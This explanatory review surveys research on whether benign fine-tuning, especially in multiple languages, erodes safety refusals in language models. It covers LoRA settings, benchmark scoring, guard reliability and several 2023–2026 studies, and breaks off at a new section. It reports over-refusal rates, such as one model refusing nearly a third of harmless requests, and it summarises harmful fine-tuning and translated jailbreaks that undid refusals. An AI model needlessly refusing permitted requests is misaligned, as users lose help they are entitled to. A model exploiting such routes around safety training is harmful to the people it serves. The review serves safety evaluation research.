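# Does Fine-Tuning in Many Languages Make Language Models Unsafe? Safety and Data Efficiency

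## Fine-tuning, refusals and data efficiency

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general chatbot on clinical notes, or a shop might use past customer conversations in every language its customers speak. Fine-tuning is routine because it costs far less than building a model from scratch. As a side effect, the model sometimes answers harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the new training data contained nothing harmful. Much of this data is multilingual, and before fine-tuning, models already refused harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others, so the languages themselves are an obvious possible cause.

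### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. This stage gives the model its languages and most of its knowledge, but it doesn't train the model to refuse requests. A model that has only been pretrained continues a question about bomb-making the way such text usually continues.

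Models learn to refuse during safety training, which comes after pretraining. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities.

Supervised fine-tuning then changes those weights again, using pairs of a prompt and a wanted answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a minimisation. Leaving out the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it is:

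minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, aᵢ is the wanted answer, θ denotes the starting weights and Δθ is the change training makes to them. The sum shrinks as the model gives the wanted answers a higher probability. If the data contain no harmful requests, no term in the sum depends directly on whether the model refuses such requests, so any change in its refusals is a side effect of learning other things.

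### LoRA and its scaling ratio

Most of the experiments on this subject don't retrain all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The model then computes with

W + (α/r)BA

where r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 16 adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the tuned model starts out identical to the original.

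The factor α/r is the LoRA scaling ratio. With r = 16, raising α from 32 to 128 raises the ratio from 2 to 8, so the same B and A shift the original weights four times as far. A larger ratio therefore moves the model further per training step, much as a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment) does. Hu and colleagues considered the two changes roughly interchangeable under Adam, the usual training algorithm. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, this is because the size of the update early in training depends on the product of α, the learning rate and the starting scale of A.

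Papers disagree about whether α is just a second learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) treats it as one and leaves the ratio fixed, listing 1 and 2 as the usual values. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) splits each weight change into a part that follows the task and an uncontrolled remainder that arises because B and A change at the same time. With learning rate η, the useful part is proportional to αη and the remainder to αη². Raising η therefore makes the update noisier, but raising α doesn't. In the paper's tests on Llama models, a large α fitted the data more closely than any tuning of the learning rate could. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found no such gain. At rank 64, an α of 32 worked best, and halving or doubling it made the loss slightly worse. But these tests used a learning rate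 already tuned for α = 32, fifty times the one at which *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* found large α best, so both results can be right.

The ratio used in a safety experiment seems to mean little without the learning rate. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data in nine languages with a ratio of 8, which looks aggressive next to the usual 1 or 2. But their learning rate was low, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and they multiply the two to get an effective rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The default settings of O'Neill and colleagues, a ratio of 0.5 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, give a similar effective rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences in rank.

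### What counts as an unsafe answer

Researchers usually measure safety by giving a model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculating the share it answers instead of refusing, called the harmful compliance rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used SORRY-Bench, a test of 440 requests covering 44 kinds of harm. On this test, an answer counts as compliance if it "provides substantial content that directly assists with the given unsafe instruction".

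Tone doesn't matter under that definition, so a polite recipe for a poison is unsafe and a rude refusal is safe. Fraser and colleagues tested how closely safety and tone are related by scoring the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech, using a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The answers came from two models they had fine-tuned on Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Average and maximum toxicity both rose in the Mistral model. The Llama model complied more often with further training, but its average toxicity changed much less, and at least one answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

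A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests (such as how to kill a frozen computer program) that a model refuses. Work across languages also needs a category for invalid answers. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) label answers safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means irrelevant or incoherent. Without that third label, a model that barely handles Javanese could be mistaken for one that is careful in it.

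Few teams can pay people to read thousands of answers, so the labels mostly come from an automatic classifier called a guard. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) report a guard-flagged rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that the guard labels unsafe or controversial. They rightly distinguish this rate from proven harm, since their human readers confirmed only part of the rise in the rate.

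### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which is a stricter measure than counting every answer that complied.

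Deliberate attacks did the most damage. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. But benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful requests or answers, also weakened safety. After a single pass through Alpaca, another widely used set of general instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the rates were slightly lower, at 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama. On Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations without deciding between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

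Fraser and colleagues found the same effect in other models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests depending on the seed, so a difference of a few points between two single runs may be due to chance. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same training questions did far less damage, which suggests that the harm comes from the new content of the data rather than from updating the weights.

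Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, which are English datasets, can weaken refusals, so the loss doesn't require multilingual data. Multilingual data could still make the loss larger or shift it to cases that nobody tests.

### Uneven refusals before any fine-tuning

Models already behaved differently across languages before anyone fine-tuned them. Also in October 2023, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, which contains 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that most developers use for pretraining. Languages with a share above 1% counted as high-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource.

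When asked plainly in English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. In the high-resource languages, the rates were 4.3% for ChatGPT and 3.6% for GPT-4. In the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), they were about three times as high, at 14.9% and 10.2%. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28%. Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to models learning many languages in pretraining while safety training concentrated on English.

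Three years later, the gap persists in general but no longer in every model. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found weaker protection in low-resource languages. They blame uneven pretraining data, a shortage of human preference data in those languages, and the poor transfer of safety behaviour from English. However, some of the starkest figures in the review are old, such as the 79% success rate for translated attacks on GPT-4 from 2023.

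Newer models give a more mixed picture. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test, and produced versions in 60 languages. They also wrote harmless twins of the requests to measure over-refusal. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Over-refusal |
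|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B-Instruct | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo fits the 2023 pattern, and an English-only test would have missed its problem completely. Llama shows the opposite pattern. Qwen shows almost no gap, and GPT-OSS avoids one but refuses nearly a third of the harmless twins. That refusal rate may be overstated, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. Gemma does better in translation here but worse on a second set of prompts. The two middle columns differ in more than language, because the translated versions also swap in new harmful details, and an average over 60 languages can hide a bad result in one of them. Even so, the direction of the gap clearly depends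 on the model. Any study of multilingual fine-tuning therefore has to compare a tuned model with the same model before tuning, in the same language. Otherwise, a weakness the model already had will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

### Data efficiency

Data efficiency is how few training examples a method needs to reach a given score on the task it is training for. If method A reaches 80% on a task with 1,000 examples and method B needs 4,000, A is four times as data-efficient at that score. At 90% the ratio could be different, or B could need fewer examples than A. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the term to tasks instead of methods, but its curves of score against number of examples work equally well for comparing methods. Many of them had flattened by 5,000 examples. Where a curve is flat, a small difference in score corresponds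 to a large difference in the number of examples, so the target score should be one the curve reaches while it is still rising.

Before the present debate, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) measured the benefit of pretraining in data. Its measure was how much more program code a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one.

LoRA reduces the memory and computation that fine-tuning needs, not the number of examples. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as much per example as full fine-tuning, provided that it is applied to all the layers and the dataset isn't too large for its small matrices to absorb. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement from the same data.

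Fine-tuning methods can also differ in how efficiently they use safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals that developers mix into the training data to protect the model. In tests by Qi and colleagues with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the untuned model's 5.5%. Nikkumbh and colleagues used only 47 refusals, repeated several times. How quickly a method learns its task doesn't reliably show how well it uses safety examples. A method that learns more from every example might also learn more from the refusals, in which case data efficiency could help safety as well as hurt it.

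### The two questions

Fine-tuning on English data alone is enough to make a model lose refusals, so a study of multilingual data has to measure what other languages add. This requires comparing models that differ only in the language of their training data, and testing each in other languages as well as the one it was trained on.

Whether a more data-efficient method loses more refusals depends on what the comparison holds equal. Suppose method B needs four times as much data as method A to reach a score of 80%. If both get 1,000 examples, A will score better, and if it also loses more refusals, that may simply be because it has learned more. If both are trained until they reach 80%, B will have gone through four times as much data, with additional changes to its weights. A could therefore look less safe than B in the first comparison and safer in the second.

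## What harmless training data in nine languages did to refusals

Hawkins and colleagues isolated the effect of the training language by giving models the same harmless examples in nine languages. Their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is the first large study of fine-tuning on harmless data in multiple languages. They found that refusals changed a lot, but in no consistent direction. After the same training, one model answered more than twice as many harmful requests as before, and another answered fewer.

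### The same thousand examples in nine languages

The training set contains 1,000 harmless examples in English, each with an instruction and a response. A language model translated them into eight other languages: Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Danish, Greek, Tagalog and Irish. Hawkins and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune six small safety-trained models: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights (1B and 3B), Qwen3 with 0.6B and 4B, and Gemma-3 with 1B and 4B. In the main experiment, each fine-tuning run used one pass through the data in one language. Including repeat runs and side experiments, the team evaluated 357 models.

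Every model responded to the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench in English, and models tuned in another language also responded to them in that language. A model tuned in Greek, for example, has one score in English and one in Greek, and the untuned model has scores in both languages for comparison.

### What a SORRY-Bench score counts

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten requests for each of 44 categories, because earlier tests had too many requests on some topics, such as fraud, and too few on others, such as self-harm. The first 24 categories cover hate speech and help with crimes, and the other 20 range from promoting extremism to giving medical, financial and legal advice. One of the requests classed as unsafe is for a lease contract for a house in New Jersey.

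Most of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested answered the legal requests, and GPT-4o complied with 30% of the whole set. In the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), they suggest that users ignore any category they consider permissible. The overall compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model helps with crimes, and a rise in it could come from either bomb recipes or lease contracts.

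The benchmark comes with its own rater, a 7B Mistral model that Xie and colleagues trained on 2,640 human judgements. They measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The rater scored 0.81, while pairs of human annotators averaged about 0.9. It recognised 93% of the answers that people labelled as compliance, but marked 9% of the refusals as compliance.

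SORRY-Bench has no separate label for invalid answers, so nonsense counts as a refusal and a broken model can look safe. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, Mistral-7B's compliance rate fell from 67% to 9% because the model could barely handle the language. The rate for Gemma-7B, which handled Malayalam better, rose from 18% to 73%.

Other raters make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and some then also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guard model, labelled many of these letters unsafe. It flagged 48.7% of answers from one 4B Qwen model after this training, up from 27.0% before. SORRY-Bench's rules would count such single-letter answers as refusals.

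Even when the answers make sense, the two raters' scores can move in opposite directions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca's general instructions, compliance on SORRY-Bench mostly rose from the first pass to the fifth, while the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged fell. The scores agreed better on larger models. This matters here because the six models that Hawkins and colleagues used include Llama-3.2-1B, and none is larger than 4B.

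Testing in other languages adds a translation step. Xie and colleagues had already machine-translated their requests into five languages and translated the answers back into English for rating. Hawkins and colleagues did the same for their eight languages, but native speakers also read all 440 translated requests in each language and rewrote the inaccurate ones. An open translation model translated the answers back into English, and reviewers checked 100 of these translations per language. The translations kept the meaning of 99% of the Hindi answers and 91% to 95% of the Danish, Portuguese, Spanish, Greek and Chinese ones. For Irish and Tagalog the figure was only 74%, so scores in those two languages are much less reliable.

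The reviewers checked the translations but not the rater's verdicts. Nikkumbh and colleagues later examined, in Korean, how often people agree with an automatic rater about a fine-tuned model's answers.

### Large rises in Gemma, falls in Qwen

The table shows harmful compliance rates, in per cent, for the smallest model of each family after tuning in three of the nine languages. Hawkins and colleagues used a LoRA scaling ratio of 8 in their main experiment and tried a lower ratio of 2 as a check.

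| Model | Tuned in | English test, untuned | English test, ratio 2 | English test, ratio 8 | Own-language test, untuned | Own-language test, ratio 2 | Own-language test, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | | | |
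| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

At the main setting, Gemma-3-1B changed most. English data raised its compliance in English by 35 points, and Hindi data raised it by another 11. In Llama-3.2-1B, the language of the data mattered more than fine-tuning itself. English data raised compliance by only 4 points, while the same examples in Portuguese or Hindi raised it by 15 or 16.

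Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer requests after every kind of tuning, and Hindi data lowered its compliance rate in English by 47 points. But its rate was 83.2% before tuning, so it had a lot of room to drop. After tuning in English, it still complied with slightly more requests than Gemma-3-1B did after Gemma's compliance rate had risen sharply.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that tuning in other languages usually amplifies the effect of tuning in English. When English tuning raised compliance, tuning in another language often raised it more, and when English tuning lowered compliance, as it did mainly in the Qwen models, other languages often lowered it further. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more for a model tested in its own tuning language than for the English-tuned model tested in English.

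Changes in compliance are reported as ratios of the tuned rate to the untuned rate, which can make changes in languages other than English look larger. Portuguese tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance by about 42 points on the English test and about 43 on the Portuguese test. As ratios, these increases are 2.4-fold and 3.4-fold, because the untuned model complied less often in Portuguese. Using ratios can even reverse the comparison with English tuning. Compliance in Hindi rose 2.5-fold after Hindi tuning, while compliance in English rose 2.2-fold after English tuning, but in points the Hindi increase was smaller, at 25 compared with 35. The amplification is real in several models, but the figure of "two-thirds of cases" depends partly on the choice of scale.

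The largest relative increase in compliance in the study was fourfold, in Gemma-3-4B tuned and tested in Portuguese. In English tests, fine-tuning mostly lowered this model's compliance. A developer who tuned it for Brazilian customers and retested its safety only in English could easily have concluded that it had become safer. This case is a stronger argument for testing in the languages a model will be used in than any average over models, because ranking the tuning languages by English test results would not have revealed the problem.

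Three passes through the data rarely changed the English results much compared with one, so the first pass had already done most of the damage. In some models, the extra passes lowered compliance in the tuning language. After five passes, compliance often fell to zero, which would give those models the best safety scores. Hawkins and colleagues read it as a sign that the models had stopped working properly.

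### The effect of the LoRA scaling ratio

Hawkins and colleagues chose the ratio of 8 so that the models would adapt from limited data. A larger ratio changes a model more per training step, so the high ratio itself could have caused the lost refusals. To check, they repeated the experiment at a ratio of 2 with the three smallest models and three languages, using three random seeds for each language.

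The gentler setting, a ratio of 2, reduced the damage to Gemma-3-1B but didn't remove it. Compliance on the English test was 30.2% before fine-tuning. At a ratio of 2, it rose to 44.1% after fine-tuning in English, 36.8% in Portuguese and 44.8% in Hindi. At a ratio of 8, it rose to 65.5%, 72.0% and 76.8%, increases about 2.5 to 6 times as large.

The order of the languages also changed with the ratio. Portuguese data did the least damage to Gemma at a ratio of 2, and English data did the least at a ratio of 8. At the lower ratio, Hindi and English were only 0.7 points apart, far less than the spread that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds of a single experiment. Any claim that foreign-language data does more damage to Gemma than English data should therefore name the ratio. For Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese and Hindi data clearly did more damage than English data on the English test at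 both ratios.

The larger ratio led to more compliance than the smaller one in all six English tests of Gemma and Llama, but in only one of their four Portuguese and Hindi tests, Gemma's in Portuguese. Llama's compliance in Hindi fell from 25.3% at a ratio of 2 to 13.7% at a ratio of 8, well below the untuned model's 23.0%. On the English test, the larger ratio brought the English-tuned and Portuguese-tuned Qwen models slightly closer to the untuned model's compliance and moved the Hindi-tuned model further from it.

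Hawkins and colleagues report compliance at each ratio, but not how well the models learned the content of the training data, which matters for the debate about data efficiency. Both settings used the same 1,000 examples, but the models at a ratio of 8 may have learned more from them, which could explain why they lost more refusals.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety studies should always tie fine-tuning to a performance goal, because otherwise the choice of settings is arbitrary. They trained mainly on questions with checkable answers because general instructions have no standard measure of success. Hawkins and colleagues could still have measured how well each tuned model predicted held-out responses in its tuning language, which would have shown whether the two ratios produced equally well-trained models.

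### Did the models simply get worse?

If fine-tuning weakened refusals by damaging the model in general, compliance should rise as ability falls. Hawkins and colleagues compared compliance on the English test with scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. Only Llama-3.2-1B showed this pattern. Compliance rose with the knowledge score in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other three models, compliance mostly fell while the score held steady or improved.

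They also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. After one pass of fine-tuning, perplexity on English Wikipedia articles fell, which gave no sign of damage. They then tested the models on harmless requests from Alpaca. Gemma-3-1B answered about as many of these as before, although its harmful compliance had risen sharply, by more than any other model's in the study. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened its refusals rather than damaging the model generally.

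After tuning, Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was collapsing, which may explain both falls, but its knowledge score and English perplexity didn't deteriorate. Over-refusal is another possible explanation, but the rater can't distinguish it from nonsense.

### Language resources

Untuned models often refuse less reliably in low-resource languages, so fine-tuning might affect refusals most in those languages. Hawkins and colleagues placed their nine languages on a published scale from 0 to 5 that reflects how much labelled and unlabelled data exists online. English, Chinese and Spanish are at level 5, Portuguese and Hindi at 4, Danish, Greek and Tagalog at 3, and Irish at 2. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this level and the ratio of tuned to untuned compliance. The correlation is 1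 if the two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Model | Test in the tuning language | Test in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 (p = 0.035) | 0.57 (p = 0.106) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (p = 0.005) | 0.16 (p = 0.689) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 (p = 0.224) | 0.40 (p = 0.288) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 (p = 0.560) | −0.11 (p = 0.772) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 (p = 0.078) | 0.24 (p = 0.533) |
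| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 (p = 0.426) | 0.56 (p = 0.114) |

The correlations in the tuning language are all positive, so compliance tended to rise more in high-resource languages. This is the opposite of what was suspected about low-resource languages. Only two of the twelve results are significant at p < 0.05, both in 1B models, and neither would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for running twelve tests. Nine languages are too few to draw firm conclusions from these correlations.

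Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that tuning in low-resource languages is safer. A small model that writes poor Irish will often fail to give useful help, and SORRY-Bench counts that failure as a refusal. Back-translation makes this worse, since a quarter of the Irish and Tagalog answers lost their meaning when translated into English. Both problems would lower measured compliance in the languages at the bottom of the scale.

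Llama's strong correlation could also reflect which languages Meta worked on instead of how much text exists online. Hawkins and colleagues write that every model's developer advertises support for all nine languages, but Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), lists only eight officially supported languages, four of which are in the study: English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Meta adds that it trained the model on a broader collection of languages. The four supported languages are all at level 4 or 5, and of the other five in the study, only Chinese ranks that high.

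On the English test, no correlation is close to significant. The amount of text a language has online doesn't predict how far training in that language will weaken refusals in English, at least in these models.

### Translation errors

Poor translations could also change a model's behaviour, since a model trained on garbled answers may learn to give them. Native speakers rated a tenth of the training examples in each language. They judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Tagalog was the next weakest, with 39% only partly accurate. Hawkins and colleagues accept that bad translations may explain the low compliance of the Irish-tuned models.

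Irish was also the only language in which tuning clearly changed perplexity, which measures how well the models predicted text in that language. The Gemma and Qwen models predicted Irish better after tuning, and the Llama models predicted it worse. It is therefore hard to tell the effect of Irish itself from the effect of the errors.

Outside Irish, translation quality doesn't explain much. Reviewers rated 86% of the Portuguese examples and 79% of the Hindi ones fully accurate, yet these two languages had some of the largest rises. They rated only 72% of the Spanish examples fully accurate, but Spanish didn't stand out in the results.

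A reviewer noticed that the first Hindi translations kept many English words, so the team told the translation model to use everyday Hindi and no Latin script. For the other languages, the team simply asked for a translation. The Hindi data therefore differ from the rest in style as well as language, and style might explain some of Hindi's strong effect.

### How far the models moved internally

None of these explanations covers all six models, so Hawkins and colleagues looked at the models' internal representations. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. They recorded the hidden state at the last fragment of 44 harmful requests, one from each SORRY-Bench category, and of 44 harmless ones. For a given layer, they defined the safety direction as

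v = (mean hidden state for harmful requests) − (mean hidden state for harmless requests)

This vector points from where the model places harmless requests, on average, to where it places harmful ones. Fine-tuning can change it, and they call the change drift:

Δv = v(tuned) − v(untuned)

The researchers compared the tuned and untuned versions four-fifths of the way through each model, where the difference between them was about at its largest. They reduced the drift vectors to the two dimensions in which they varied most, which captured 65% to 78% of the variation, and then calculated each tuned model's distance from its untuned original.

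Models that drifted further did not always lose more refusals. English tuning caused the largest drift in five of the six models, yet the English-tuned versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

How compliance changed with drift depended on the model. In both Llama models, compliance rose most when drift was smallest, and the models returned to refusing when drift was larger. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more when drift was small, and their compliance moved back towards its starting level when drift was larger. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent pattern.

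To explain this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small update disturbs the boundary between harmful and harmless requests without building a new one. The model then has no clear way to classify some requests and falls back on a default, which is to answer in the Llama models and to refuse in the larger Gemma and Qwen models. A larger update reorganises the model's representations more completely, so it can tell the two kinds of request apart again.

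This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The defaults are inferred from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain, and the researchers observed the safety direction but did not alter it to test whether refusals would change. The English-tuned models could also account for much of the correlation. They drifted the most but changed little in behaviour, and with only nine languages per model, one such point has a lot of influence. Their large drift may be due to the test requests being in English, since training on English text changes how a model processes English.

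Distance also doesn't show where a model has moved. Refusals change when harmful requests cross the refusal boundary, which can happen after a short move and may not happen after a long one. Hawkins and colleagues found that English-tuned models ended up in a different region from the others, and that models tuned on related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, often ended up near each other. So English tuning may do less damage because of the direction of the drift rather than its size.

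The scaling-ratio experiment also makes it hard to accept that smaller changes are more dangerous. In Llama-3.2-1B, the larger ratio led to more compliance on the English test for every tuning language, whereas the default theory seems to imply that gentler updates would do more damage. The results can be reconciled, because the scaling-ratio experiment compares step sizes within a language and the drift result compares languages at the same step size, but the drift result doesn't justify training more aggressively.

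### Larger models and mixed languages

Many companies fine-tune models larger than 4B. Hawkins and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-8B and Qwen-14B, using English and Hindi data and the gentler ratio of 2. Much as before, the Qwen models started with high compliance rates that fell by amounts that depended on the language, while the Llama model complied more in English after tuning. But English data raised Llama's compliance more than Hindi data did, the opposite of the result for Llama-3.2-1B at the same ratio. The model family seems to predict whether compliance rises or falls, at least in Llama and Qwen, but which language does the most damage can change with size even within a family.

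Each training run also used data in only one language. A company that serves customers in several languages would more likely combine its data in one run, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did with English, Korean and Chinese. Results for single languages don't show the effect of such a mixture. If English data leaves Llama-3.2-1B almost unchanged and Hindi data raises its compliance by 16 points, the effect of a half-and-half mixture could be anywhere between the two, or outside that range if the languages interact.

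## How much of the measured rise people confirm

In November 2026, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from the AI company Cohere, on a mixture of harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that an automatic rater flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. Native Korean readers who checked the rater's verdicts agreed that the tuned model gave more unsafe answers, but the rise they found was only about 40% to 75% as large.

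### One model, three languages

The training data contained 600 instructions with their answers, each in all three languages, for a total of 1,800 rows. Nikkumbh and colleagues used LoRA with a scaling ratio of 2 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which give the same effective rate as in Hawkins and colleagues' main experiment. Each run made three passes through the data, and the team repeated the training with three random seeds.

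They then tested the model on 291 of MultiJail's harmful requests, in the three training languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. Their guard, Qwen3Guard, labels each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately labels whether it is a refusal. They also ran the guard on answers to harmless requests. The table gives the untuned model's rates in per cent and the changes in percentage points, averaged over the seeds. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

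| Test language | Harmful requests: flagged | Change | Harmful requests: refused | Change | Harmless requests: flagged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9 | +0.9 | 71.1 | −5.3* | 1.6 | +3.7* |
| Korean | 5.2 | +12.7* | 59.8 | −10.3* | 5.6 | +5.5* |
| Chinese | 8.6 | +4.4* | 66.3 | −8.1* | 4.8 | +7.5* |
| Swahili | 6.2 | +0.3 | 50.9 | −9.3* | 10.4 | +2.5 |

The English interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8, so a small rise in English is still possible. The largest rise isn't always in Korean. On a second set of 200 harmful requests, the flagged rate rose by 11.8 points in Chinese, 10.5 in Korean and 1.8 in English.

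The Korean rise remained when the team varied the procedure. They had cut off answers at 256 tokens (words or word fragments), which truncated 34% of the untuned model's Korean answers at one seed but only 8% of the tuned model's. When they generated the truncated answers again at greater length, the rise was 13.2 points. When they counted only answers labelled unsafe, the rate rose from 2.7% to 12.7%. A smaller dataset that people had written or edited produced a rise of 9.4 points, and the rise was 10.1 points for Tiny Aya Earth, a regional variant of the model. But all these checks rely on the same guard, so they don't test whether its labels are right.

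### Which results were predictions

Nikkumbh and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing three main predictions before running the tests: the flagged rate would rise more in Korean than in English, refusals in Swahili would fall, and a repair method called SafeGrad would keep the flagged rate in Korean lower than ordinary fine-tuning would. They already knew the results for one seed, so only the other two count as confirmatory tests. All three predictions held in both.

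Everything else is exploratory, including some checks that the team registered after seeing earlier results. They ran many checks without correcting for how many they ran, so a few of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The confirmatory evidence also comes only from the guard's labels. People read answers only from the seed whose results the team already knew, and that seed had the highest Korean rate of the three (19.2%, compared with 15.5% and 18.9%).

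### What the guard labels mean

Counting controversial answers as flagged makes the measure stricter. Qwen (2025), the developer of the guard, defines content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on context or on the safety policy in use. To find examples, Qwen trained stricter and more lenient classifiers on one half of its data, applied them to the other half, and labeled an example controversial when the two kinds disagreed. The label therefore marks borderline cases and gives little indication of how serious the harm would be.

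Qwen advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data. Korean is third with 10%, and all the languages outside the top thirteen together make up less than 6%. The guard should therefore be better at Korean than at Swahili.

Nikkumbh and colleagues checked the guard by labelling 120 answers themselves, 30 in each language, without seeing its verdicts. They required 80% agreement. The guard met that standard in English and Chinese, and only just in Korean, with exactly 24 of 30. With so few answers, the true Korean agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The guard fell short in Swahili, but nobody on the team reads Swahili, so they labelled English translations. Three other guards agreed with only 18 to 22 of the 30 Korean labels, so the team used none of them to score the runs.

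### Four Korean readers

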